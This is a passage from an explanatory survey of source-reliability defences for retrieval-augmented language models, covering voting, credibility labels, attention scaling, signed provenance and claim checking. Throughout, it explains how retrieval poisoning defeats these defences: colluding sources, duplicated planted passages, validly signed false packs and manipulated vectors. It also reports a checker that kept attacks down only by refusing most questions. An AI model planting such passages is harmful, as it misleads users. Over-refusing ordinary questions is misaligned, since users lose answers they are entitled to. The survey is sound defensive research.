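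The gap between the reliability figures matters more than their exact values. On four of the questions, precision was 0.50 without the rule. With the rule, it was 0.55 when the highest and lowest figures were 0.25 apart and 0.80 when they were 0.65 apart. Widening the gap to 0.89 brought no further improvement. With so few questions, these numbers are only a rough guide.

The researchers also tried adjusting the scores after each question according to which sources had been useful. They used the correct answers to do this, which a working system would not have. Even so, the scores for blogs, users' posts, AI-generated text and unknown sources never changed, because those types never reached the top five. If a type's starting score is too low, this method may never correct it.

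### A cut-off and the sites nobody has rated

A cut-off treats unrated sources more harshly. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system that Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues entered in DRAGUN, a 2025 contest at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Entrants had to generate questions a careful reader would ask about a news article, then write a report to help readers judge whether the article was trustworthy.

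For each question, the system retrieved 1,000 documents, reranked them by relevance and used a small OpenAI model to classify the top 100 as relevant or not. It then looked up each website's reliability score in a dataset that combines ratings from NewsGuard and others, and kept the top three relevant documents from sites scoring at least 0.7. Sites missing from the dataset were scored 0.0.

A source that nobody had rated got a score of zero, even if it was a reliable local newspaper. The Admiralty Code separates unreliable sources from those that nobody can judge yet, but a single number from 0 to 1 cannot show the difference.

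Changing the default score would not help much, because a cut-off of 0.7 excludes a site that starts at 0.69 as well as one that starts at zero. The filter works as an allowlist of every rated site that scores 0.7 or more, and like other allowlists, it handles new sources poorly. But the list is much longer than most organizations could write themselves, and changing the cut-off is easier than reviewing thousands of sites.

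When fewer than three documents passed, the system kept "all qualifying relevant documents" in the top 100. The paper doesn't make clear whether these still had to meet the trust threshold. If they did, the model would have had very few documents to use on obscure subjects. Otherwise, the system would have readmitted unrated and badly rated sites on those subjects, where an attacker has the least competition.

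Scoring unrated sites as zero also distorts measurements. Alwasiak and colleagues found that reranking by relevance raised the average trust score of the retrieved sites, and took this as a sign that reranking promoted better sources. But the average also rises when the reranker replaces a good unrated site with a mediocre rated one.

The contest's human assessors gave the final reports low marks for how well they supported what a reader needed to know. The average score over 30 articles was about 0.08, the best was 0.31, and nine articles scored zero. The team entered only one version of the system, so it is impossible to say how much the cut-off contributed to the low scores. The team mainly blames other parts of the system, including some it had no time to finish.

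### Letting sources vote

If several sources answer the same question, the system can count their answers and give more reliable sources more votes. RA-RAG, which Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, introduced, does this without any human ratings. It estimates reliability in advance from a set of test questions:

1. For each question, the system searches each source separately, and a language model answers using only that source's documents. If they contain nothing useful, the answer should be "I don't know".
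2. A checking program compares each answer with the documents behind it and changes unsupported answers to "I don't know". Another program groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. Every source starts with one vote, and the most popular answer to each question wins.
4. The system calculates each source's reliability, *w*, as the share of its answers that matched the winners. "I don't know" doesn't count against it.
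5. Each source gets a new voting weight, *v* = *N* × *w* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. The system then repeats the vote and the calculation until the weights settle.

The check in step 2 is important because without it, a source would get credit or blame for answers it never gave. When a source's documents were irrelevant, Llama 3 8B still gave the correct answer 26% of the time, apparently from memory, and made up an answer 23% of the time. The check reduced these figures to about 4% and 5%.

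Here is an example with five sources and five questions. T is the true answer, and x, y and z are different false ones.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | x | y |
| 2 | T | T | x | T | y |
| 3 | T | T | x | y | T |
| 4 | T | T | x | y | z |
| 5 | T | T | x | x | x |

In the first round, T wins the first four questions, but x wins the fifth by three votes to two. A and B matched four of the five winners, so their reliability is 0.8 and their new weight is 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 3. C, D and E each matched two, so their reliability is 0.4 and their weight is 1. In the second round, T wins the fifth question by six to three. A and B now match all five winners, so their weight rises to 4. C, D and E each match one, so their weight falls to 0, and further rounds don't change these results.

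The system identified which sources to trust and corrected a wrong majority answer without being given any correct answers. This worked because C, D and E made different mistakes on most questions.

Now suppose that C, D and E belong to one owner, who publishes the truth on the first four questions and the same lie on the fifth. The lie wins the first round by three votes to two. C, D and E have matched every winner, so each gets a weight of 4, while A and B get only 3 because they told the truth on the fifth question. The lie then wins the second round by twelve to six, and every round after that. If the owner had told the same lies through all three sources on all five questions, A and B would have had a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1, so their votes for the truth would have counted against it.

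Sources that carelessly copy each other do the same damage to reliability scores as sources that conspire. Researchers have modelled copying between sources since at least 2009 but have not found an easy solution. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) applies this kind of modelling to the answers of 13 AI agents. In a pilot on 128 yes-or-no questions, neither its methods for handling dependence nor an older method of estimating reliability from agreement did significantly better than a plain majority vote. The pilot is weak evidence, because only two of the agents were given the passage each question was about.

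Hwang and colleagues built nine artificial sources, each with documents on about 60% of the questions. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The study did not test collusion. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, on questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

| Bad sources out of nine | Plain majority vote | RA-RAG | Weighted vote with true reliabilities |
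|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost exactly as well as a system that knew the true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were nearly always wrong. It relies on agreement between sources, which worked here because each bad source picked independently from nine false answers. With seven bad sources, an average question gets about 1.5 votes for the true answer and 3.9 for false ones. Those 3.9 votes are spread over nine answers, or about 0.4 each, so the true answer still gets more votes on average than any single false one. If the seven bad sources had all given the same false answer, it would have received all 3.9 votes and beaten the true one.

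The researchers also tested the method on real sources by having GPT-4o-mini check claims by two politicians and a news account on X against the top 20 Google News results. The estimated reliability was 0.175 for the first politician (the true figure was 0.165), 0.539 for the second (0.606) and 0.660 for the X account (0.738). The estimates are good, but the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the search results may well have included reports of its verdicts. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method would be harder to use on specialized topics, where there is less to compare a source with.

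Querying every source separately would take many model calls for a large collection. RA-RAG therefore queries sources from most to least reliable and stops once four have given an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources whether or not they had anything relevant lowered accuracy to 68.9%.

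A new source has no weight until it has supplied answers to enough test questions that other sources also cover. This is a reasonable precaution, but an attacker can get around it by filling a new site with accurate material copied from elsewhere, then adding false information once the site has a high weight. A hacker who takes over a reliable site gets its weight immediately. RA-RAG calculates its weights in advance, so it would keep using the site's old weight until the next update.

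Scoring sources by agreement also penalizes a source for being the only one to get something right. A specialist site's reliability score drops each time it corrects a popular misconception. A system that simply rewards agreement also encourages publishers to repeat what everyone else has published. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) points out that sources adapt to whatever a system rewards, and proposes a way to score agreement that is meant to make honesty the best strategy.

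### Training the model to use a score

An intermediate design calculates the reliability score outside the answering model and leaves the discounting to the model. The model reads every passage, so a low-scoring one can still contribute if it contains something useful. However, models in earlier experiments responded very unevenly to stated reliability.

One solution is to train language models to use credibility labels. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called Credibility-aware Generation. The researchers put a label of high, medium or low credibility before each passage in existing question-answering datasets. They gave GPT-3.5 each question with its labelled passages and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation of the answer that took the labels into account. They then trained Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to produce these explanations.

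The training labels reflected only each passage's relevance. For testing, the researchers also used labels that accounted for age and source. Each passage started with a level for relevance and dropped one or more levels if it was too old. Its final label was the lower of that level and its source's level. A highly relevant article from an unreliable site would therefore be labeled "low", as would an irrelevant article from a reliable one.

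The table shows accuracy on two of the tests. In the first, 80% of the passages were outdated or irrelevant. In the second, a news quiz with four options per question, 75% of the articles were fakes written by language models.

| Use of labels | Outdated, GPT-3.5 | Outdated, Mistral 7B | Fake news, GPT-3.5 | Fake news, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 59.8% | 23.1% | 20.4% |
| Labels in the prompt | 67.3% | 67.9% | 40.8% | 31.5% |
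| Passages labelled "low" removed | 76.9% | 80.0% | 29.1% | 22.3% |
| Labels in the prompt, after training | – | 83.5% | – | 61.3% |

Without labels, both models scored below random guessing on the news quiz. Training nearly doubled Mistral's accuracy with labels, to 61.3%. Mistral had learned to use labels from examples about relevance, so its improvement on fake news is good evidence that the skill carries over to new reasons for distrust. But the source labels in this test were always correct, because the researchers knew which articles were fake. A model that followed them perfectly should have scored higher than 61.3%, provided the real articles contained the answers.

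Removing the passages labelled "low" worked well on outdated material but badly on fake news. The fake news result is surprising, because removing every fake should have left only real articles. It probably happened because the labels mixed relevance with reliability, so the filter also removed real articles that the software had scored as a poor match. Anyone who combines several judgments into one score should check what the score will be used for.

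Inaccurate labels can make a trained model much less accurate. On MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several documents, the trained Llama 2 7B got 34.0% right when software assigned the labels and 62.6% when the labels correctly identified the passages with the evidence. On ASQA, another dataset, the difference was less than one point.

The training may be less necessary for models that reason before answering. When Pan and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to analyse each document's content and credibility first, its accuracy rose without further training, from 67.3% to 80.6% on the outdated material and from 40.8% to 45.0% on the fake news.

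### Reducing attention to doubtful passages

CrAM (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's calculations directly instead of relying on the model to interpret a label. A language model contains many attention heads. For each word, a head assigns weights to the words before it, and these weights add up to 1. CrAM multiplies the weights on each passage by that passage's score, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

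Suppose an attention head gives 0.2 of its attention to the question, 0.3 to an accurate passage and 0.5 to a false one. If the accurate passage has a reliability score of 1 and the false one has a score of 0, the weights become 0.2, 0.3 and 0. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.

Doing this in every head harms the model, presumably because some heads serve other functions. To choose which heads to change, the researchers gave the model 100 questions, each with a false passage. They measured how much the probability of the false answer fell when they removed one head's attention to that passage, and ranked the heads by the size of the drop. They used another 100 questions to decide how many of the top heads to change. With perfect reliability scores, Llama 3 8B answered 36.9% of Natural Questions correctly when CrAM changed only the selected heads and 22.4% when it changed all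 1,024.

The table shows how Llama 3 8B did on two datasets. GPT-3.5 scored the passages by reading them, except where the table specifies perfect scores.

| What the model received | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 20.6% | 55.7% |
| Four sound passages | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| Four sound passages and one false one | 16.0% | 36.8% |
| The same five, with scores in the prompt | 24.2% | 49.5% |
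| The same five, minus any with low scores | 26.6% | 57.7% |
| The same five, with CrAM | 30.7% | 62.2% |
| The same five, with CrAM and perfect scores | 36.9% | 64.4% |

With one false passage among five, the model did worse than if it had retrieved nothing. CrAM recovered most of the lost performance and scored about four points higher than removing the low-scored passages. On the two older models that Deng and colleagues tested, Llama 2 13B and Qwen 1.5 7B, CrAM beat removal by only one to three points. On Llama 2 13B, it also did better than Pan and colleagues' trained model.

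With perfect scores, deleting the false passage would leave the four sound ones, and CrAM's results are close to those in the second row of the table. The case for reducing a passage's influence instead of deleting it therefore rests on scores being imperfect, as they always are in practice. CrAM sometimes did better than the four sound passages alone. Deng and colleagues think this is because some of the fake passages revealed the true answer by mentioning it in order to deny it.

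CrAM creates another problem by rescaling the scores in each set so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If three good passages scored 8, 9 and 10, their scores would become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the first passage would get no attention from the selected heads. An unrated source given a cautious middling score could likewise lose all its influence in those heads whenever the other sources are well rated. The other heads can still attend to such a source's passage, so it may keep some influence.

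CrAM also requires access to the model's internal workings, so a company running an open-weight model could use it, but a developer using Claude or GPT through an API could not.

### Scoring the passages against one another

*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needs no record of a source, so it can score even a newly registered site. It assumes that sound passages resemble one another. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the squared distance between two lists measures how different the passages are. CrEst then estimates how far each passage is from a hypothetical, perfectly true one.

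Write *d*(A, B) for the squared distance between passages A and B. If the passages' errors are unrelated, A's squared distance from the truth is

½ × [*d*(A, B) + *d*(A, C) − *d*(B, C)]

and its credibility is 1 divided by that figure. Suppose A and B are 2 apart, and C is 6 from each of them. A's distance from the truth is ½ × (2 + 6 − 6) = 1, and so is B's. C's is ½ × (6 + 6 − 2) = 5. A and B therefore get a credibility of 1, and C gets 0.2.

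An attacker can easily exploit this. If A and B are identical planted passages and C is honest, *d*(A, B) is 0 and A's distance from the truth is ½ × (0 + 6 − 6) = 0, which makes A's credibility infinite. More honest passages or rewording the copies would weaken the effect, but the formula still treats similarity as evidence of truth.

Adila and colleagues acknowledge that CrEst may give bad passages high scores when most of the retrieved passages are bad. They consider this rare, citing a large study of search results from 2016. That is reasonable for ordinary searches but not for attacks, because an attacker can target a single question.

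The system can use the scores to scale attention, much as CrAM does, or to label passages in the prompt. When it labels passages, it asks the language model the same question several times, each time with scores from a different embedding model, and picks the answer most similar to the rest. With Mistral 7B, this raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points on four sets of short-answer questions. With Gemma 7B, it raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 42.7% to 73.8% but lowered it on HotpotQA from 26.6% to 22.6%. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of embedding models, so part of the gain probably came from asking the question several times.

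Most of these tests used ordinary search results, in which a bad passage is usually irrelevant rather than false, so CrEst may have been detecting irrelevant passages. A passage that gives the wrong year of birth is much harder to detect, because it otherwise resembles the correct one. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the correct answer in some passages with another word of the same kind. As they corrupted more passages, the distances among the sound passages became more like the distances among the corrupted ones, and the scores became less useful.

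### Filter, rank or tell the model?

Ge and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they used the same source ratings in all three places. Their dataset, CONFACT, contains claims for which Google's top ten results included both supporting and opposing pages. GPT-4 identified 611 such claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict in 287 of them.

The researchers tried removing documents from low-credibility sources, adding a credibility score to each passage's relevance score, and placing a description of the source beside each passage in the prompt. They tested each method with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings alone, which left some sources unrated, and again with a language model's background checks covering the unrated sources.

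The table covers the 287 confirmed claims. The correct answer was "no" for 236 of them, so a system that always answered "no" would be right 82% of the time. The figures are therefore F1 scores averaged over the "yes" and "no" claims, which would be low for such a system. All the models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning first.

| Use of source ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
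| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Filtering, expert ratings | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Filtering, gaps filled | 58.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |
| Ranking, expert ratings | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Ranking, gaps filled | 64.2 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Description in the prompt, expert ratings | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Description in the prompt, gaps filled | 68.1 | 68.1 | 70.8 |

Only the descriptions in the prompt helped all three models. Filtering with expert ratings made almost no difference, and ranking with them made every model worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that a single number loses much of what a description contains, and that the most credible source often doesn't have the most useful evidence. Removing a misleading page can also remove the context a model needs to identify the claim as false.

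Filling in the missing ratings made filtering worse, probably because a mistaken background check could now remove a good document. It did no harm when the ratings were put in the prompt, where the model could still read the document and compare it with the others. It improved ranking, perhaps because unrated sources had been ranked at the bottom, as they were in the DRAGUN system.

The gains from the descriptions are small. Ge and colleagues report a ten-point improvement in F1 for Llama 3.1, but the largest gain in their results between prompts of the same style is about four points. When prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, expert descriptions raised Mistral's score by more than four points, while descriptions with the gaps filled lowered Llama 3.1's by about as much. Without source information, GPT-4o was not clearly better than the open-weight models at resolving these conflicts.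 Newer models that respond more strongly to a source's stated accuracy might gain more from a good description but also be misled more by a bad one.

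## Checking a document's origin and its claims

A reliability score is useful only if the system attaches it to the right source. A provenance check can detect an AI-generated page posing as a journal article if the journal signs its articles, but it does not test whether an article is true. A claim verification module is meant to test truth by comparing individual statements with other evidence. People call a document "verified" after either check, so the two are easy to confuse.

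### How a signed document enters a collection

Suppose a repair firm wants to add a pump manual to the collection its chatbot searches. The manual lists a safety valve's opening pressure as 6 bar, and an attacker wants the chatbot to answer 9 bar.

1. The manufacturer runs the manual through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing the 6 to a 9 gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
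2. The manufacturer puts the hash in a short file called a manifest, along with a version number and an expiry date, and signs the manifest with a private key that it keeps secret.
3. The repair firm's software checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. It then hashes the manual it received and compares the result with the manifest.
4. The software also checks that the version is newer than the one it already has, that the manifest hasn't expired and that the manufacturer hasn't cancelled the key.
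5. If everything matches, the software adds the manual and writes an entry in its ingestion record: where the file came from, when it arrived, its hash, who signed it and who approved it. Each passage cut from the manual keeps a link to that entry.

A hash alone would not stop the attacker, who could replace both the manual and the listed hash. The signature would, provided the firm got the public key from the real manufacturer. If the manufacturer later withdraws the manual, the firm can use the ingestion record to find and delete every passage that came from it. Each entry in the record can also include the hash of the previous entry, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

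In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested a system of this kind in which devices with no internet connection receive signed "knowledge packs" of passages. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, checking a pack of 950 passages took about 4.5 milliseconds, while computing the vectors, the lists of numbers that the search compares, took nearly 29 minutes. Both researchers work for a company that sells related software, but they have published their code and data.

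They sent the device a series of bad packs and compared a basic check with a fuller one.

| Pack sent to the device | Signature and hashes only | All checks |
|---|---|---|
| A passage changed after signing | Rejected | Rejected |
| Search index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| An older version | Accepted | Rejected |
| The current version sent again | Accepted | Rejected |
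| Past its expiry date | Accepted | Rejected |
| Built for a different search model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a cancelled key (two variants) | Accepted | Rejected |
| Properly signed, with false passages | Accepted | Accepted |

An older version of a document is dangerous because its signature is still valid, even if the document contains a figure that the publisher has since corrected.

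These checks are easy to get wrong. The researchers' first version accepted a signature from any key in its list, but checked for cancellation only on the key named in the manifest. A pack signed with a cancelled key therefore passed if its manifest named the current key. The researchers found the flaw during review and reran the tests.

Few other published systems work at this stage. Xu and colleagues list D-RAG, a 2025 system that decentralizes provenance records and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which extends cryptographic provenance from the evidence to the finished answer. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) protects the sources' reliability scores by keeping them on a blockchain, a shared log that no single party can easily rewrite. This stops a data owner from secretly improving its own score,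 but the blockchain also preserves any scores that were wrong when recorded.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), commercial products from four large vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, can log or cite retrieved documents, but none provides cryptographic provenance for the collection itself.

### What a valid signature misses

The last row of the table reports the most serious result. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis took 30 questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five passages asserting a wrong answer, then signed the new pack with the publisher's real key. The model then answered none of them correctly. It gave the planted answer 14 times, declined to answer 15 times and gave some other answer once.

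A model this small is easy to mislead, and planted passages filled nearly all three places in its input. A stronger model with more evidence might not have been misled, but the signature would have been just as valid. *Beyond the Document* (2026) notes that a signature authenticates the signed statement, not the facts in it.

A signature also doesn't show that the parts of a pack agree with one another. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) studied packs that come with ready-made vectors. The search uses only the vectors, so a harmless-looking passage with a false vector can be retrieved for unrelated questions. They added a note stating that the requested information was not in the collection and gave it a vector that put it in the top three results. Correct answers fell from 75% to 39%.

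The device in that test compared each of the publisher's vectors with one it had computed itself, but it used a loose tolerance to allow for low-precision arithmetic. With a much tighter tolerance, the note reached the model on only 2% of questions. It would be better for the device to replace the publisher's vectors with its own, so that the publisher has no vectors to manipulate.

Text can also enter by a route that the check doesn't cover. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about UK building standards. The system uses LightRAG, which retrieves passages along with descriptions from a graph of facts that it builds automatically. A filter removed passages from any document whose hash was not in the manifest, with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

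The second part of He's thesis showed that this good result was partly misleading. When the experiment left a genuine amendment off the manifest, its wording still reached the model in 14 of 16 measurable cases. The wording came through the graph, whose descriptions did not record which document they came from. Planted text reached the model the same way. The thesis therefore recommends checking documents before the software builds anything from them.

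The filter could not distinguish a forged amendment from a genuine but unregistered one. It treated both as unknown and removed their passages. Like any allowlist, it excludes new documents until someone registers them.

Most pages on the open web have no signature to check, which is the larger obstacle. HTTPS, the secure connection that browsers use, authenticates the website that sent a page. That is enough to enforce an allowlist, but it doesn't establish who wrote the page or whether the site has edited it since. The C2PA standard attaches signed records of origin and editing to photos and other media, but *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) points out that anyone who copies a file can strip the record out.

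Provenance checks are much better suited to closed collections, such as manuals, regulations and hospital guidelines, than to the open web. A closed collection has few publishers, and the operator knows who they are. On the web, a search system that accepted only signed pages would lose nearly all of them, and if it also accepted unsigned pages, an attacker could leave theirs unsigned.

### Checking one claim

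Suppose the repair firm's chatbot also searches the web and finds this sentence on a blog: "The Model 7 pump, redesigned in 2024, has a safety valve that opens at 9 bar." A claim verification module could handle it like this:

1. **Split the text.** A language model turns the sentence into statements that can be true or false separately. One is that the manufacturer redesigned the pump in 2024, and another is that the valve opens at 9 bar.
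2. **Find independent evidence.** A search for the valve claim returns the signed manual (6 bar), an inspector's test report (6 bar), a dealer's page (9 bar) and a review that doesn't mention the valve.
3. **Judge each document.** The manual and the report contradict the claim, the dealer's page supports it, and the review is irrelevant.
4. **Decide.** The module can pass the claim, flag it for the answering model or a person, or drop it.

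Counting documents gives two to one against the blog. But the dealer may have copied the blog, in which case its page adds no support. Or the redesign may have raised the pressure, which would make the manual and the report out of date. The sensible decision is to flag the claim and look for a newer manual.

If the search had found nothing about the valve, the module would have had to either drop what might be the first accurate report or let through a claim that nobody can confirm. The same would have been true of Germain's hot-dog championship.

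*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models perform the third step. It splits an answer into claims and, for each claim, labels each document separately as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. The first of its two scores is the share of claims with at least one document on each side. The second is the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that take either side, averaged over all the claims. The valve claim counts as a conflict, with a ratio of 2/3. FActScore, an older method, would have marked it as supported because one document supports it.

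In June 2026, they reported results on 2,293 claims with sets of documents, some of which conflicted. Gemini-3.5-Flash correctly judged whether there was a conflict for 93% of the claims. It missed about 10% of the real conflicts and wrongly reported one for about 2% of the other claims. The researchers examined 50 of the roughly 150 errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the benchmark's labels, so the model's true accuracy is probably somewhat higher.

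Even a low false alarm rate adds up in a long answer. If an answer contains 20 sound claims and the module has an independent 2.3% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.977²⁰, or about 37%.

The cost also adds up because the module has to compare every claim with every document, so six claims and ten documents require 60 judgments. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the benchmark took about 9.7 seconds per item. Running the judgments in parallel would save time but wouldn't reduce the cost. A system could save money by checking only the main claims or by showing the model all the documents at once. Showing them all at once often lowers accuracy, because the model tends to merge or overlook contradictory details.

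### Before the answer or after it

A module can check passages before they reach the answering model, or it can check the finished answer. The later check often compares the answer only with the passages the model received. This takes little computation because it needs no new search, and it can catch details that the model made up. However, it doesn't catch a false claim that the model repeated accurately from a passage.

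Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran this kind of check on the answers from their poisoned pack. They used a small entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. It gave the planted answers an average probability of 0.92 of following from the passages. The model was right, since the passages did assert those answers. Of the 14 planted answers, 13 were accepted. A simpler test, which checked whether the answer's words appeared in a passage, rejected the other one.

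A similar check in He's thesis appeared to work much better, but the configurations that included it kept the attack success rate below the target by refusing 69% to 80% of the attacked questions. They also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by up to 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, the checker never found a contradiction and reported only that it could not confirm the answer.

Checking new text before it enters the collection avoids this circularity, if the collection already contains the correct fact. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used another small entailment model to compare updates with the existing text and detect those that silently changed a fact. They measured how often it ranked a bad update as more suspicious than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.18, so it usually ranked the harmless update as more suspicious. A copy that changes one fact shares nearly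 all its words with the original, and the model treated this overlap as agreement. It might well have accepted a manual that gave 9 bar instead of 6.

A search for near-identical text scored 0.998, but an attacker can defeat it by rewriting the whole passage. RAGShield, a more specialized alternative, compares numerical claims across sources and over time. Xu and colleagues name it as one of the few defences that their designers tested against attackers who knew how they worked.

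### Telling the answering model about a problem

Once a module has found a conflict, it can report it to the answering model, which can then answer again. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues did this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model chose between two answers after reading ten documents from Google. In a second condition, the prompt also told the model to weigh the evidence. In a third, the model checked its first answer for conflicts before answering again.

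| Model | Documents only | With an instruction | After conflict feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

Feedback helped every model, though the instruction alone produced between a quarter and two-thirds of the gain. Where the check found a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right ones wrong. Correcting wrong answers is harder in practice than in this two-option format, where a model that abandons a wrong answer automatically gets the right one.

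One of the spoiled answers was about whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The model had chosen the benchmark's answer, that only importing and selling gum are illegal. It switched after the feedback because several authoritative-looking documents described chewing gum as the offence. The method treats every document equally, so an error that appears in many documents can displace the correct answer.

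The obvious remedy is to weight documents by trustworthiness. The researchers tried a simple version in which a model first assessed how trustworthy each document was. Accuracy for gpt-oss-20b rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, or one or two more correct answers on TruthfulQA's roughly 800 questions. This is a poor result for having a model assess sources, but it is a weak test of source ratings in general because the researchers tried only one model, used no expert ratings, and relied on ordinary Google results, which may not have included many really bad sources.

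A warning can also fail when the evidence is absurd. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 clinical questions and the trials that answered them, and replaced the treatment throughout with invented words, unrelated medical treatments, everyday objects or toxic substances. They gave the resulting 809 altered sets of evidence to nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

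The models usually drew the same conclusions as they had about the real treatments. In one altered trial, 7% of children with ear infections who received "hammer" were still in pain after 48 hours, compared with 25% of those on a placebo. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model, concluded that a hammer relieved pain better than the placebo. Qwen2.5-7B wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)", apparently guessing the original drug. Even when prompted to be sceptical, no model chose "uncertain" much more often for the altered evidence than for the original. The average increase was below 13 percentage points for every model.

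The researchers then had Gemini-2.5-Flash read the question and the evidence and flag anything false or dangerous based on its general knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B received these warnings, their reasoning showed more awareness that something was wrong, and they chose "uncertain" slightly more often. But they still tended to follow the evidence. Asking each model for its own answer before showing it the trials had a similarly small effect.

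Following the evidence is partly defensible here because the questions asked what "these studies" showed. The researchers don't argue that a model should always overrule its sources, but they conclude that prompt changes are not enough and that the problem probably needs better training. That seems right for the warning they tested, though they tried it on only two small models.

They did not test the stronger option of withholding flagged evidence. A pipeline that removed the hammer trial would not have depended on Qwen to act on a warning. But the inspector's mistakes would have mattered more, since the pipeline could also have removed a surprising but genuine trial. General knowledge doesn't help with a made-up drug name, which looks much like the name of a new drug.

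### Who checks the verifier?

The verifier is usually another language model, and it often searches the same web as the first one. Anyone who doubts the first model's judgment has reason to doubt the verifier's too, and would have the same reason to doubt a third model added to check the verifier.

The usual reply is that judging one claim is a narrower task than writing an answer from dozens of passages, so even the same model should do it better. The earlier experiments on impossible statistics and misleading research documents support this. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that models detect contradictions in retrieved evidence but still act on the planted claims.

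Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B write three-paragraph reports from documents known to disagree. Between 50% and 56% of the claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others, and detailed instructions to acknowledge disagreement made little difference. By contrast, Gemini-3.5-Flash had spotted about 90% of conflicts when judging single claims.

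The comparison favours the reply, but it is imperfect because different models did the two tasks and the scoring can penalize a fair report. If a report attributes one view to one source and the opposite view to another, the method may split this into two claims and count both as conflicts.

A narrow task can also be too hard for a weak model. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used a small entailment model to check finished answers. On ordinary questions, it scored only 0.50 to 0.64 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. They attribute some of this poor performance to the clumsy way their software turned questions and answers into statements.

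The reply is most convincing for the step in which a model compares a claim with a document. A capable model can easily see that the manual and the blog disagree about the valve, but deciding which to believe requires evidence from elsewhere, and an attacker may have planted that too. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a defence that checks documents on entry, at retrieval and when generating the answer, with a panel of models from three vendors. The last two checks recover the right answer only while planted text is a minority of what the system retrieves. Models from different vendors may have different weaknesses, but they all read the same passages.

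The regress has to stop at something people have decided to trust, and a signed collection is a reasonable choice. The repair firm's chatbot could search the open web but compare every pressure it found with the manufacturer's signed manual. To change the answer, an attacker would then have to steal the manufacturer's key, corrupt someone who holds it, or get a wrong pressure past the comparison. This works only for claims the manual covers, and it would not catch the manufacturer's own mistakes. For other claims on the blog, such as whether a rival's pump is more reliable, the verifier would have to go back to the web or leave them unconfirmed.

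## Filtering out planted passages

For topics its signed manual doesn't cover, the repair firm's chatbot has to rely on the open web, where it may find nothing to check a claim against. Content filters don't need a second source because they check for signs that someone planted a passage rather than whether it is true. An attacker has to get a passage retrieved for a particular question and then make it outweigh the other passages, and doing either tends to leave traces. These filters miss honest mistakes, which leave no such traces.

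### Signs of planting

Unusual wording is the oldest sign. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each word, given the words before it)

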